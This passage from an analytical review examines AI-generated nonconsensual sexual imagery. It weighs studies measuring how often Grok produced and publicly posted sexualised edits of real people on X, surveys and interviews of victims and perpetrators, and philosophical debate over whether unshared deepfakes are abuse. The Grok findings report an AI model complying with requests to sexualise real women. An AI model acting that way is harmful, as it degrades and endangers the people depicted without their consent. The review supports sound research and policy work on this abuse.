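The researchers also did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs. They say they cannot tell how many of the pictures were made without the consent of the person shown, how many originals were already sexualised, or how many images were generated from text alone. Later accounts often omit these caveats. Dupré writes of millions of nonconsensual images, and Fontana and colleagues of millions of sexualised images "of real people", but the estimate does not establish that millions of the images were nonconsensual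 or that millions showed real people.

Two other counts support the general picture. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Only 6 percent of the 20,000 images showed a recognisable public figure. Grok almost certainly produced sexualised pictures of women in very large numbers, without the agreement of a great many of them.

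Conger and colleagues compare the total with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes. The comparison is fair for speed and reach but misleading for severity, because the videos were sexually explicit, while many of the Grok images showed a person in a bikini.

### A sample of 50,000 Grok conversations

Fontana and colleagues measured only how often a user explicitly asked Grok for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one. They call such pictures nonconsensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), which means sexualised AI images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

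X had turned down the researchers' application for research access, so they set up ten accounts that loaded Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and saved the 20 or so most recent conversations on each visit. This gave them an approximately random sample of about 2 million conversations. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041.

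They first used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that handles both text and images, to flag conversations in which the user had explicitly requested NSII and Grok had complied. One researcher then read all 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, judging about two in five to be false positives. The team used a single reader to limit how many people had to look at the material.

To check the model, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which it had marked as NSII. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.73 on both questions, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, whether the person was the same before and after the edit, and whether the result was intimate. The model found more than 98 percent of the cases identified by their majority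 vote.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that the model probably missed few cases, but that may be too optimistic. The test was so small that a rate of 98 percent means about one miss. In the full set, the model passed over 18 conversations for every one it flagged. If one in every hundred of those it passed over was a real case, there would be more than 450 further cases and the prevalence would be closer to 4 percent. A single miss is too little evidence to tell whether this is true.

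The published prevalence is 2.94 to 3.05 percent of the conversations in which Grok made an image. The higher figure counts all 1,526 cases, and the lower one leaves out 57 in which users wrote as though they were the person pictured. The other 1,469 requests referred to somebody else, which is a reasonable proxy for a lack of consent but doesn't prove it, because users sometimes have permission.

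Three percent looks tiny beside the January figures, but the counts differ in almost every respect.

| Source | Period | Examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | A photorealistic sexualised person, including in swimwear | 65% |
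| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The whole Fontana sample comes from after X's January restrictions. The narrower definition must account for some of the drop from 65 to 3 percent, and nobody has applied the same test to the earlier images, so how much the restrictions contributed is unknown. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank, but they do show that it persisted. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, usually at a few percent of each day's image conversations and once at slightly over 6 percent.

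The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone who asked for an image. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56 percent of the total, and the nine most active accounted for 20 percent.

### What people asked for, and of whom

Fontana and colleagues used a language model to group summaries of the 1,526 conversations into recurring types of request, and kept 11 types. The most common were making the person's clothing more revealing (60 percent of conversations), changing it for a sexualised outfit (54 percent), and removing clothes or otherwise increasing nudity (42 percent). Other types changed the pose or viewpoint, the size of body parts, or the scene around the person. Three quarters of the conversations involved two or more types.

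Most of this falls short of full nudification. Users typically changed a real photograph in steps, many of which would look harmless in another context, since plenty of people ask for a change of outfit in a picture of themselves. The abuse lies in the combination of the request, the photograph and the result. The 2017 test for a "sexual" image covers these pictures fairly well because it doesn't require nudity, while definitions that do would miss many of them.

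In 86 percent of the conversations, the user targeted one person. The model labeled 81 percent of all the people targeted as feminine and 19 percent as masculine. In a sample the researchers checked, 99.5 percent of these labels were right. The imbalance was larger among the downloadable models that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, where 96 percent of those made to depict a real person depicted women. Musk and Donald Trump were among the most frequent targets in the conversations.

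The figures on who the targets were are much less reliable. The model classed 25 percent as content creators, 24 percent as celebrities and 23 percent as private individuals, with politicians, adult performers and others making up the rest. But it was right only 52 percent of the time, and the human checkers often disagreed with each other. It is hard to tell from a photograph and a profile whether somebody is a private person with an active account or a minor influencer. Fontana and colleagues say the 23 percent is conservative because some private people probably ended up in other categories. Some people classed as private may also belong in other categories, so it is safer to conclude only that private individuals are a substantial group of unknown size.

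The study covers only public activity on X, so it cannot show how people used Grok privately. Conger and colleagues found in January that the app and website still let users generate sexual content. The study also leaves out deleted conversations, what happened to a picture after Grok posted it, and how the people depicted experienced it. Its sample begins seven weeks after the episode peaked. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's platform.

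### The technologies behind the pictures

Chatbots and nudification sites depend on other companies' services. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources, including research papers, journalism, laws and technical documentation, to map 11 kinds of technology that play five roles.

| Role | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; the apps, sites and chatbots through which people use them | Nudification sites |
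| Distribution | Distribution channels | X; MrDeepFakes |
| Proliferation and discovery | Communities of deepfake makers; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores |
| Infrastructure | Platforms for sharing code and models; critical services such as hosting and sign-in | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudification sites in one audit |
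| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card companies, PayPal and cryptocurrency services |

The map shows how much of the Grok episode was concentrated in one company. Ding and colleagues tested the map on five news headlines from 7 to 9 January. Grok was both the AI model and the interface, and X was the distribution channel. The headlines also covered a Telegram group whose members shared ways of misusing Grok, the app stores that offered it, and the payments X began to require for some uses. On the older route, unrelated businesses and volunteers usually supplied these parts.

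Five headlines can show that the map's labels fit a new case, but not that the map is complete. The map also doesn't show which of its 11 technologies matters most, and the history it collects is mixed on this point. Reddit's ban moved a community to another site, and Civitai's moved models to another platform. But MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a single service provider withdrew. Ding and colleagues also point out that nobody has established which AI models run the nudification sites.

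### Changes of scale and changes of kind

Image generators make sexual fakes faster, cheaper and easier to produce. These are changes of scale, but they matter a great deal to the people affected because they change who is likely to be targeted. A good fake once took a practised editor days of work and a lot of footage, so its maker usually chose somebody famous. Now it takes one photograph and a few cents, and a classmate is as easy to target as a celebrity.

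An AI-generated sexual image needs no intimate original, so it differs in kind from a leak but not from older fakes. A person who never took or sent a nude photograph could not be the victim of a leak, though she might be secretly filmed. Nudification removes that protection from anyone with an ordinary photograph online, and advice not to send nudes does nothing to prevent it. But a woman whose head somebody pasted onto another body in 2010 had no original nude either, and the 2017 definition already covered her.

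Even before image generators, hackers and men with hidden cameras were often strangers to the people they exposed. With a generator, a stranger no longer has to break into an account or get near a changing room. This also makes it easier to target people the user knows, and requests on 4chan suggest that many users want to do so. The data from X show whose picture a user asked for, but not whether the user had ever met that person.

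Image generators give companies a new role in making, and sometimes publishing, these images. Someone who used photo-editing software made the abusive image himself, and the software company never saw it. A nudification site makes the image on request and charges for it. In the public Grok cases, a user made the request, xAI's system produced the image, and an account that xAI runs published it.

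Grok's public images are first posted by the chatbot's own account, which fits awkwardly with definitions written for an individual perpetrator. UNFPA's definition requires one or more individuals to commit the act, and the user who requests the image still meets that condition. McGlynn and Rackley's definition has no such limit, and its "distribution" covers whoever first posts a picture. On a plain reading, the company behind Grok therefore both made and distributed the picture.

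The dispute over whether creation alone is abuse hardly matters for public Grok images, because they are shared as soon as they are made, and even a definition limited to distribution would cover them. It matters more than ever for nudification sites, open-weight models and private chatbots, since a user can now make hundreds of pictures of a real person that nobody else will ever see.

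## Do victims, perpetrators and the public treat synthetic images as the same abuse?

Victims, perpetrators and the public mostly treat synthetic images as the same abuse, although the evidence is stronger for perpetrators and the public than for victims. Sir Oliver Heald claimed in 2016 that manipulated images do less damage than leaked ones. To test this, researchers would have to measure harm in the same way among people whose real images were leaked and people who were targeted with fakes. The main studies don't do this. The interviews deal almost entirely with one group or the other, and the surveys either combine the two groups or ask the public only about fakes.

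### What victims of leaks and secret filming describe

McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’*, interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, 25 each in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, between November 2017 and July 2018. It was the largest interview study of the subject when it appeared. They thought that a list of psychiatric symptoms would miss much of the harm, so they grouped what people told them into five themes:

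- Social rupture: the abuse split people's lives into before and after, and changed how they saw themselves, their bodies and other people.
- Constancy: the harm did not end, because the pictures might still be online and anyone could post them again.
- Existential threat: people lived in dread of the next message, and some kept searching pornography sites for themselves.
- Isolation: they withdrew from friends, family and the internet.
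- Constrained liberty: many women felt unsafe, especially around men, and limited where they went and what they did.

None of the five themes requires a real picture. Describing the constancy of the abuse, one woman said, "There is no end to it, there is no stop", and a fake that has spread online is just as hard to take back.

McGlynn and colleagues also found that the form of the abuse did not determine how much harm people suffered or what kind. Leaks, threats and secret recordings hurt people in similar ways, whether the perpetrator was a partner or a stranger. But only "a very small number" of the 75 had experienced digital alteration, so the finding is mainly about real pictures and gives limited support for putting synthetic images in the same category.

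Most of the participants answered adverts or heard about the study through networks, so they already thought of themselves as victims, and 89 percent were women. The interviews probably overrepresent severe harm. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) covers a broader sample of 16,693 adults in ten countries, whom YouGov surveyed in mid-2023. Of these adults, 22.6 percent reported at least one kind of image-based sexual abuse since they turned 18. Of those, 61.4 percent reported some harm from their most significant experience, most often to their mental health (33.4 percent). Men were more likely than women to say they were fine with it or found it funny, and women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health.

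This survey could have provided the missing comparison, because it asked about digitally altered images as well as filming, theft, threats and sharing, and asked which of these acts were part of each person's most significant experience. But Umbach and colleagues report the harms for all the acts together, so their published figures don't show whether people whose images were faked reported more or less harm than the others.

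### What victims of deepfakes describe

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 25 Australians in June 2024. Fifteen were victims of sexual deepfakes, eleven of them women, and ten were perpetrators, eight of them men. A recruitment company invited people from its database, and the interviews, by audio call, averaged 48 minutes.

Many of the victims' stories are much like those in the 75 earlier interviews. One woman began getting messages at work about an OnlyFans account in her name. The account mixed her own pictures with images of her face on another woman's naked body. Another said her former partner had put her head on pornographic pictures to humiliate her in front of her family because she was leaving him. She described it as a matter of control. A third learned from a stranger's email that a picture of her was on a website, and she never found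 out who sent the email.

However, the article is mainly about what happened and why, and covers the effects only briefly. It shows that the abuse takes similar forms but cannot show that the five themes apply to deepfakes as strongly as to leaks.

Victims sometimes played the abuse down. One said "I was never physically harmed", and another thought the man who circulated her picture had meant it as a stupid joke. Flynn and colleagues suggest that this may be a way of coping. The victims who ranked their experience were comparing it with physical violence, not with a leak of real photographs, and someone whose real pictures leaked could make the same comparison. Their remarks therefore give Heald little support.

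The police seem to have played it down too. Three victims tried to report the abuse, but none of the reports led to action. Officers told one woman to "just delete the photo". Several other victims never went to the police because they were embarrassed or expected officers not to care. None of the ten perpetrators had faced legal consequences.

### Why people make them

Flynn and colleagues found four motives: money, a wish to cause harm, approval from friends, and curiosity about the technology. The first three are also known motives for abuse with real images. Four victims described blackmail by people they had met online, in two cases after a video call in which the victim did nothing sexual. The wish to cause harm came up only after a breakup or a rejected advance. One man, angry at an ex-boyfriend who he said had cheated on him, posted fake nudes of the ex on dating apps under a false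 profile.

Seven of the ten perpetrators said they had also abused people with real images. This is the best evidence that perpetrators treat abuse with real and synthetic images as the same sort of activity, though ten people is a tiny sample. Some also mixed the two. One belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures from a woman's OnlyFans account. The group considered her "fair game" because she had posted the originals herself. The originals were real and sexual, the edits were fake, and she had agreed to neither the editing nor the sharing, so the case would be hard to classify as either a leak or a fake.

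One man did see a difference. He described sharing a real picture of a woman he had slept with as showing off a "trophy", whereas with a deepfake he wanted his friends to admire his skill. Both are ways of winning status among men at a woman's expense. Flynn and colleagues compare the deepfake motive to research on men who took pride in their skill at taking upskirt photographs, so pride in technique isn't new either.

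Curiosity about the tool was the most distinctive motive, though rarely the only one. "You just want to see what's possible", one perpetrator said, and several were surprised at how easy it was. Many also described what they had done as a joke. These accounts need some caution, because people who have harmed somebody have an obvious reason to claim curiosity or humour rather than malice. All ten perpetrators had shared what they made, so the study doesn't cover people who generate images and keep them.

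### One survey, two rates

Two papers from the ten-country survey give quite different figures for synthetic images. In the 2025 paper, 8.0 percent of respondents reported that somebody had digitally altered their face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) used the questions about "deepfake pornography". In that paper, 2.2 percent of respondents reported being victims in some way, and 1.2 percent said that somebody had created such a picture of them, less than a sixth of the rate for digital alteration.

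The wording probably accounts for most of the gap. "Digitally altered" covers ordinary photo editing, while "deepfake" suggests a particular technology that many respondents knew little about. Far more people reported being victims when the question described the act than when it named the tool. This is a practical reason to define the abuse by what somebody did, because a person whose classmate pasted her head onto a nude may not know or care what software he used.

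Flynn and several co-authors found an even higher figure in an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Over 14 percent said that someone had created, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. That question covered more acts, so the figures are not evidence of a decline.

In the ten-country survey, 9.4 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women reported digital alteration. This is surprising because women make up the great majority of the people in the sexual deepfakes and Grok edits that researchers have collected. Umbach and colleagues suggest that women may be less likely to find out, because men often share such images with each other. Men may also be more likely to learn of a fake because the people who made it tell them. One perpetrator in the Australian interviews made fake sex scenes of his male friends for bachelor parties and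 printed images on T-shirts. Surveys miss abuse that victims don't know about, and internet samples miss images that nobody posted, so neither gives the true ratio of male to female victims.

### What the public thinks

Respondents in all ten countries considered deepfake pornography harmful, even though few knew much about it. According to Flynn and colleagues' summary of the results, women condemned it more than men did and were more likely to want it to be a crime.

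Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that somebody had made a deepfake of them without their consent. The scenarios varied what the deepfake showed, who had made it and why. Respondents strongly opposed creating such images and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. The most common reason for opposition was the lack of consent, while those who found creation acceptable most often said it did no harm. Some respondents were more accepting of people who sought the images out.

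*'It's still abuse'* (Henry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest vignette study so far, with 7,231 respondents in Australia, the UK and the US. These respondents too condemned sexual deepfakes strongly and knew little about the technology. They found a deepfake of an intimate partner less acceptable than one of a celebrity, and one made for distribution less acceptable than one made only for the maker's own use.

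The two studies' results on partners are compatible because the studies compared different things. Brigham and colleagues varied who made a deepfake of the respondent, and respondents judged a partner more leniently than a stranger, provided that the partner meant no harm. Henry and colleagues varied whom the picture showed. Somebody can think that a deepfake is less alarming when a partner makes it as a tasteless surprise than when a stranger does, and also that faking a picture of a partner is a worse betrayal than faking one of a film star.

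These variations don't show that the public puts fakes in a different category from leaks, since people would probably also say that posting a stolen photograph is worse than keeping it. A study of whether people regard fakes as less serious would have to give respondents matching vignettes that differ only in whether the picture is real. The closest evidence is a 2021 experiment by Kugler and Pace, which Umbach and colleagues summarise. Its respondents considered creating and posting deepfake pornography highly harmful and deserving of punishment even when a label told viewers it was fake, so their objection did not depend on anyone being deceived.

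People's answers to vignettes do not always predict what they do. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (Döring and Le, 2026) cites a survey in three countries in which 3.2 percent of adults admitted creating, distributing or threatening to distribute AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, and 18.0 percent said they had viewed such images. Some viewers may have come across the images by accident, but the proportion is still high for something the public condemns in surveys. It is consistent with the more tolerant attitude to seeking out deepfakes that Brigham and colleagues found.

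### From hidden cameras to deepfakes in South Korea

South Korea has a long enough history of this abuse to show whether deepfakes replaced older practices or grew out of them. Cha, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *My Body is Not Your Porn*, traced it from the 1990s using 47 academic papers, 59 news articles and four laws. They divide it into four overlapping eras:

1. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, people copied and sold videotapes, and used early computer networks to find them.
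2. From the mid-2000s, tiny cameras made secret filming in changing rooms, toilets and trains easy, and file-sharing sites distributed the footage.
3. In the late 2010s, organised groups on the messaging service Telegram blackmailed people into producing sexual images and sold access to them.
4. From the late 2010s, members of Telegram groups turned ordinary photographs of women they knew into sexual images, first by hand and then with AI.

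Cha and colleagues find the same kind of male group in each era. On Soranet, a website that closed in 2016 after 17 years, men had to submit voyeuristic pictures to get full membership, and other members rated the women in them. A later Telegram group, apparently of serving soldiers, asked members for photographs of female colleagues to use in deepfakes. In both cases, men had to supply pictures of women to belong to the group, and it made little difference whether a picture was a real nude or a photograph for making a fake one.

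People profited from both hidden-camera videos and deepfakes. In the hidden-camera era, some owners of file-sharing sites secretly ran the companies that victims paid to remove the videos, so they earned money from both sharing and removal. In the deepfake era, operators sold image generation through Telegram bots, and one such group had more than 220,000 members. Some people who ran deepfake services had started as customers.

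Women who protested against the abuse made the same connection. About 6,000 women rallied against deepfakes in Seoul in September 2024, and Cha and colleagues compare the rally with the protests against hidden cameras that began in 2018.

This is good evidence that in South Korea deepfakes belong to the same social practice as earlier image-based abuse. It is weaker evidence of how common each practice was, because Cha and colleagues chose prominent cases and relied heavily on the press. They were also looking for patterns that recur over time, which made them more likely to find continuity.

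The one major change they identify is that victims have become less and less likely to notice the abuse. In the first era, the woman on the tape generally knew that somebody was filming her. With a hidden camera she didn't know, but the perpetrator still had to put the camera where she was. Making a deepfake takes only a photograph from her social media profile, and she may never learn that the deepfake exists.

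Cha and colleagues argue that consent is the wrong test for this abuse, because nobody can refuse something they don't know about. They are right about laws that depend on whether a woman objected, or whether somebody filmed her "against the will" she had at the time. But the definition of image-based sexual abuse depends on whether the depicted person agreed, not whether she refused, and a woman who doesn't know about a picture hasn't agreed to it. Cha and colleagues also say that creating a sexual deepfake is harmful even with consent, which seems too strong, because somebody who pays a freelancer for an AI-generated nude of herself has not suffered violence.

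### Where the harms match and where they may differ

For the harms that most clearly match, the evidence on synthetic images is still thinner than the evidence on real ones.

| Harm | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Humiliation | Women told McGlynn and colleagues that they felt degraded and ashamed, and that the worst part was their families knowing | Victims told Flynn and colleagues that men made fakes to humiliate them or make them feel helpless |
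| Harassment | One woman received racist and misogynist abuse over her pictures | Perpetrators sent fakes to victims' friends and relatives, or demanded money |
| Withdrawal | Many victims closed or restricted their social media accounts | Döring and Le say that using deepfakes to shame women journalists, activists and politicians threatens women's part in public life |

In the table, withdrawal from public life has the weakest evidence for synthetic images. Döring and Le cite a 2025 article on human rights law for the claim and give no figures, and the Australian interviews do not measure how many victims left social media or changed jobs. The mechanism is still plausible. Döring and Le argue that a sexual picture can damage a woman even if it is fake, because other people already judge women for being sexual. They add that men face nothing equivalent, which goes too far. One perpetrator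 in Australia made fakes of a male friend whom others teased for seeming gay, and the joke depended on a prejudice about men.

When a real photograph leaks, people may not believe that the woman never agreed to its release, or may blame her for taking it, whereas with a deepfake they may not believe that the image is fake. A man who threatened a friend with a nude deepfake told her that "no one would know", and that he would say she had sent it to him. The image would have served as false evidence of her behaviour as well as a fake picture of her body. His threat was realistic, since Umbach and colleagues cite several studies in which people were poor at spotting deepfakes.

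A woman who denies that a fake image of her is real has to prove that the event it shows never took place, possibly to an employer or her parents, and she may not have the original photograph to show them. Convincing fakes may help someone whose real picture has leaked, because she can now claim that it is AI-generated. None of the interview or survey studies measured how often people believe either kind of denial.

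Abuse by strangers may be more common with synthetic images, since a stranger needs only a photograph. Flynn and colleagues found more friends and strangers among the perpetrators, and fewer partners, than in their earlier survey. They list this as one way deepfake abuse is distinct, but they also attribute the small number of partner cases to how they recruited people, which is the safer explanation. Other evidence suggests that many victims know the perpetrator. Döring and Le found that in Reddit posts about deepfake pornography, the victims were often women in the perpetrator's close social circle. In the ten-country survey, which covers all forms of image-based sexual abuse, almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners.

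Who the perpetrator is matters because part of the harm described in the 2020 interviews came from betrayal. Some women lost trust in partners, friends or men generally after somebody close to them shared a picture. This part of the harm may be smaller when a stranger makes a fake, because he isn't betraying a relationship. A fake by a friend or colleague may damage a woman's trust nearly as much as a leaked picture, even if she never sent him anything.

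A victim who never learns of an image cannot feel humiliated by it or appear in any interview study or survey of victims. Not knowing is more typical of synthetic images than of leaks, but a woman secretly filmed in a changing room may not find out either. The distinction here is between images made in secret and images that a woman shared with someone. In the vignette studies, people judge a picture less severely if nobody else sees it, but that doesn't settle the harder question of whether it still wrongs her.

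Face swaps also have a second victim, the pornographic performer who did not agree to that use of her work. Döring and Le note that research and public debate have largely left performers out. The interviews and surveys focus on the person whose face appears, so they contain almost nothing on how face swaps affect the performer whose body is shown.

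## Which synthetic images does the definition leave unsettled?

The deepfake victims whom researchers interviewed all knew about the pictures, which showed their own faces. It is less clear that the category covers synthetic images that never leave the maker's computer or that show no real person.

The 2017 definition of image-based sexual abuse has five elements. Somebody creates or distributes an image, the image shows a real person, it is sexual, it is private, and the person did not consent. Eight cases, all involving adults, test these elements:

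- A university student nudifies a photograph of a fellow student and posts the result.
- He makes the same picture and shows it to nobody.
- A user has a chatbot put a politician in a bikini, and the picture appears as a public reply to her post.
- A user gets a sexual picture of a real woman by giving an image generator only her name.
- Somebody makes an obvious drawing of a real person, or a picture of a lookalike.
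- A sexual picture shows an invented person.
- A face swap puts one woman's face on a pornographic performer's body.
- A developer trains a model on people's photographs, and users make sexual pictures with it.

The posted nude of the fellow student meets all five elements, as long as "private" refers to control over how she appears sexually. In every other case, at least one element is weaker or its purpose is in doubt.

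### Is it abuse if nobody else ever sees the picture?

The 2017 wording covers the unshared picture, but people disagree about whether it should. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman called the problem the "pervert's dilemma", and Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, retells his example. A woman puts ordinary pictures of herself online. A man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her, with technology that guarantees that she can never learn of it and that nobody else can ever obtain it. Öhman expected most people to think that the man had still done something wrong. But three beliefs then conflict:

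- Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
- Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally not wrong.
- If nobody can discover or share the deepfake, no morally relevant difference separates it from the fantasy.

Öhman accepted that a single deepfake under these conditions is no worse than a fantasy. He thought the wrong lay in the practice as a whole, which men direct mainly at women and which helps degrade women as a group. Kirkpatrick objects that the same deepfake would also wrong a rich, white, heterosexual man, so gender oppression can't be the whole explanation. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, adds that arguments about women as a group leave out the woman in the picture, who seems to have a grievance of her own.

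These are good objections to Öhman's answer as an account of what the man did to that woman. They matter less to the definition, which classifies kinds of acts. A practice can be abusive, and so belong in the category, even if one instance of it changes nothing for the person it depicts.

de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, does look for a wrong against the individual. She proposes a right to digital self-representation, which people violate when they use data from someone's face or voice to portray her realistically in ways she would object to. Part of her case comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that people must not treat one another merely as means. The rest concerns the face, which is central both to a person's own sense of who she is and to how others recognise her. Women who found deepfakes of themselves described an urge to protest that it wasn't them, and de Ruiter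 takes this as a sign of how hard it is to disown a moving image of your own face.

Neither part of the argument deals well with a deepfake that its maker keeps private. Kirkpatrick points out that such an image can't affect how other people see the person. The Kantian part doesn't require an audience, but it seems to rule out fantasies too, because a man who fantasises about a colleague is also using the thought of her for his own ends.

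In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) think the problem is power. They describe deepfake pornography as "virtual domination", in which users pick a particular woman and make her image do whatever they want, as casually as people choose pizza toppings. A sceptic can answer that controlling a picture is not controlling a person. This seems right in Öhman's example, where the man can do nothing with the file except look at it. In ordinary life, though, a man with a realistic nude of a colleague on his phone has power over her, because he could send it to her employer and she depends on his deciding not to.

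Several legal writers base their arguments on this risk. In *Virtual Violence and Harms Beyond the Screen*, Hobbs (2026) criticises the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, for not recommending in 2022 that making such images be a crime. She argues that it overlooked the chance that the maker would later share the picture or a hacker would leak it. But if risk were the only problem, a man who deleted the picture after an hour would have done very little wrong.

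Clare McGlynn argues in Durham University's *Deepfake porn* (2024) that creating a sexual deepfake without consent "is itself a violation", so on her view a man who makes one and never shares it has still wronged the woman it depicts. *The 'new voyeurism'*, which she later wrote with Rüya Tuna Toparlak, proposes that the law treat the creation of sexual deepfakes as a new form of voyeurism. The comparison is useful because it shows that sexual abuse doesn't require sharing or discovery. A man who watches a woman through a hidden camera wrongs her even if he records nothing and she never finds out.

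The comparison with voyeurism is weaker at explaining how a deepfake differs from a fantasy. The voyeur sees the woman's actual body, which she had kept from him, while the man with the deepfake sees a body that software made up. Both men treat a particular woman as a sexual spectacle without asking her, but a man who only imagines her does that too.

McGlynn and Toparlak also describe an "invisible threat" to all women and girls, which doesn't depend on anyone discovering a picture. A woman can't know whether somebody has made one of her, so she has reason to worry about every photograph she posts. McGlynn (2024) adds in *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, a briefing for a parliamentary bill, that leaving creation unpunished risks making non-consensual sexual activity seem normal. Both arguments are plausible, but like Öhman's they concern the practice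 of making such pictures, and a single picture that nobody could ever find adds almost nothing to the threat.

Benn's argument comes closer to the depicted person's own complaint. She separates consent to a sexual act from consent to an image of it. If a host hides a camera in a holiday flat, the guests have consented to sex with each other but not to the recording, so the wrong lies in making the image. She argues that an image can be "of" somebody either because it looks like her or because it has what Benn calls a material connection to her, meaning that it derives from a photograph of her. Editing the photograph need not remove either connection, so a sexual image made from it still needs her consent, whoever sees it.

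The argument is weakest where it moves from recordings to fabrications. The hidden camera example is persuasive partly because the camera records what the couple really did in private. Someone who doubts that an undiscoverable deepfake is wrong will probably also doubt that fabricating an image requires the same consent as recording one. Benn reasonably replies that invading someone's privacy is itself wrong because they haven't consented, but this doesn't show that fabrication requires consent when imagination doesn't.

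Kirkpatrick tries to supply that difference. He compares the deepfake to a trespass that does no damage, which still wrongs the owner because she has an interest in deciding who may enter. He argues that people likewise have an interest in deciding who may use their face and body to generate new performances. A fantasy stays in the mind, even if a yearbook photograph prompted it, whereas a deepfake uses data from a person's pictures to produce an object outside the maker's head, and deleting the file doesn't undo that use of the pictures.

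This is the best answer to the dilemma because it explains why sharing makes the wrong worse without being what makes it wrong. Kirkpatrick concedes a "genuine intuition stalemate" with people who see a private deepfake as a fantasy with better technology, and says his account is for those who already think it wrong. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers he criticises, doubt that making a deepfake and keeping it entirely private is inherently wrong.

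Öhman's conditions hardly ever hold in practice. Someone who uses a nudification site or an online chatbot sends the woman's photograph to a company, whose system makes the picture, so he is not the only party involved. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home comes closer to meeting the conditions, but even he can't guarantee that nobody will hack, borrow or repair his computer. This is a good reason to keep unshared images in a category meant for real conduct, even if it remains unsettled whether an undiscoverable picture wrongs the person it shows.

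### Does a sexual image need nudity?

The 2017 definition doesn't require nudity. McGlynn and Rackley chose "sexual" over "sexually explicit" because they worried that the narrower phrase would exclude an upskirt photograph of a woman wearing underwear. Their test is whether an image exploits a person's sexual identity, not how much skin it shows, so a picture of a politician in a bikini can qualify.

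A bikini is also ordinary clothing on a beach, so the picture alone doesn't settle the matter. Benn's account of context starts from the philosopher Michael Rea's observation that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. For Rea, material is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. Benn adds that moving a picture into a new setting can therefore create a new need for consent. Her example is a bikini photograph that somebody puts on a hard-core website.

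Rea's test probably excludes many of the bikini edits on X. The audience for a public reply to a politician includes her supporters, her opponents and people scrolling past. Most of them won't use the picture as pornography, and many may just laugh at it. McGlynn and Rackley's test fits these edits better, because a picture can exploit a woman's sexual identity to humiliate her without arousing anyone.

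The answer then depends on the surrounding facts. A satirist who shows a minister in swimwear because she went on holiday during a crisis is commenting on something she did. A stranger who responds to her budget speech with a picture of her posed sexually in a bikini is inviting her audience to look at her body instead. The second picture is sexual on any sensible reading of the 2017 test, while the first probably isn't. Many cases will fall between these two, including the edits of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, which may have been mockery with little sexual meaning.

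Whether the picture is private depends on the same judgement. McGlynn and Rackley's reasoning about streakers would exclude a real photograph of the politician on a public beach, but she never chose to appear as she does in the edit, so if the edit is sexual, it is also private.

A sexualised picture posted in reply to a politician can also harm her when everyone knows it is fake. Rini and Cohen use the term "illocutionary harm" for illegitimately forcing someone to say something they would rather not say. They illustrate it with a legend that Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, supposedly just to make the man deny it. The politician must likewise either respond to the picture or leave it unanswered under her own post. But a fake speech could inflict the same harm, so this harm doesn't help to show that the picture is sexual abuse.

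Whether sexual fakes deserve their own category is also disputed. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes, because if selling sexual pictures is a job like any other, faking them should be no worse than faking any other kind of picture.

One possible answer in Benn's account is that consent works differently for sex. A relative can sometimes agree to surgery on behalf of an unconscious patient, but nobody can agree on her behalf to sex or to a pornographic picture. Someone who holds that view can still think sex work is permissible, because the worker gives her own consent. A fake sexual picture also exposes a woman to shaming that a fake advertisement usually doesn't.

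### Who counts as the depicted person?

When a user generates an image from a woman's name alone, without uploading a photograph, she is usually still the person depicted. Benn borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and doesn't mean to depict him. The user, however, meant to depict the woman, and the model could produce her likeness only because it had learned it from training pictures.

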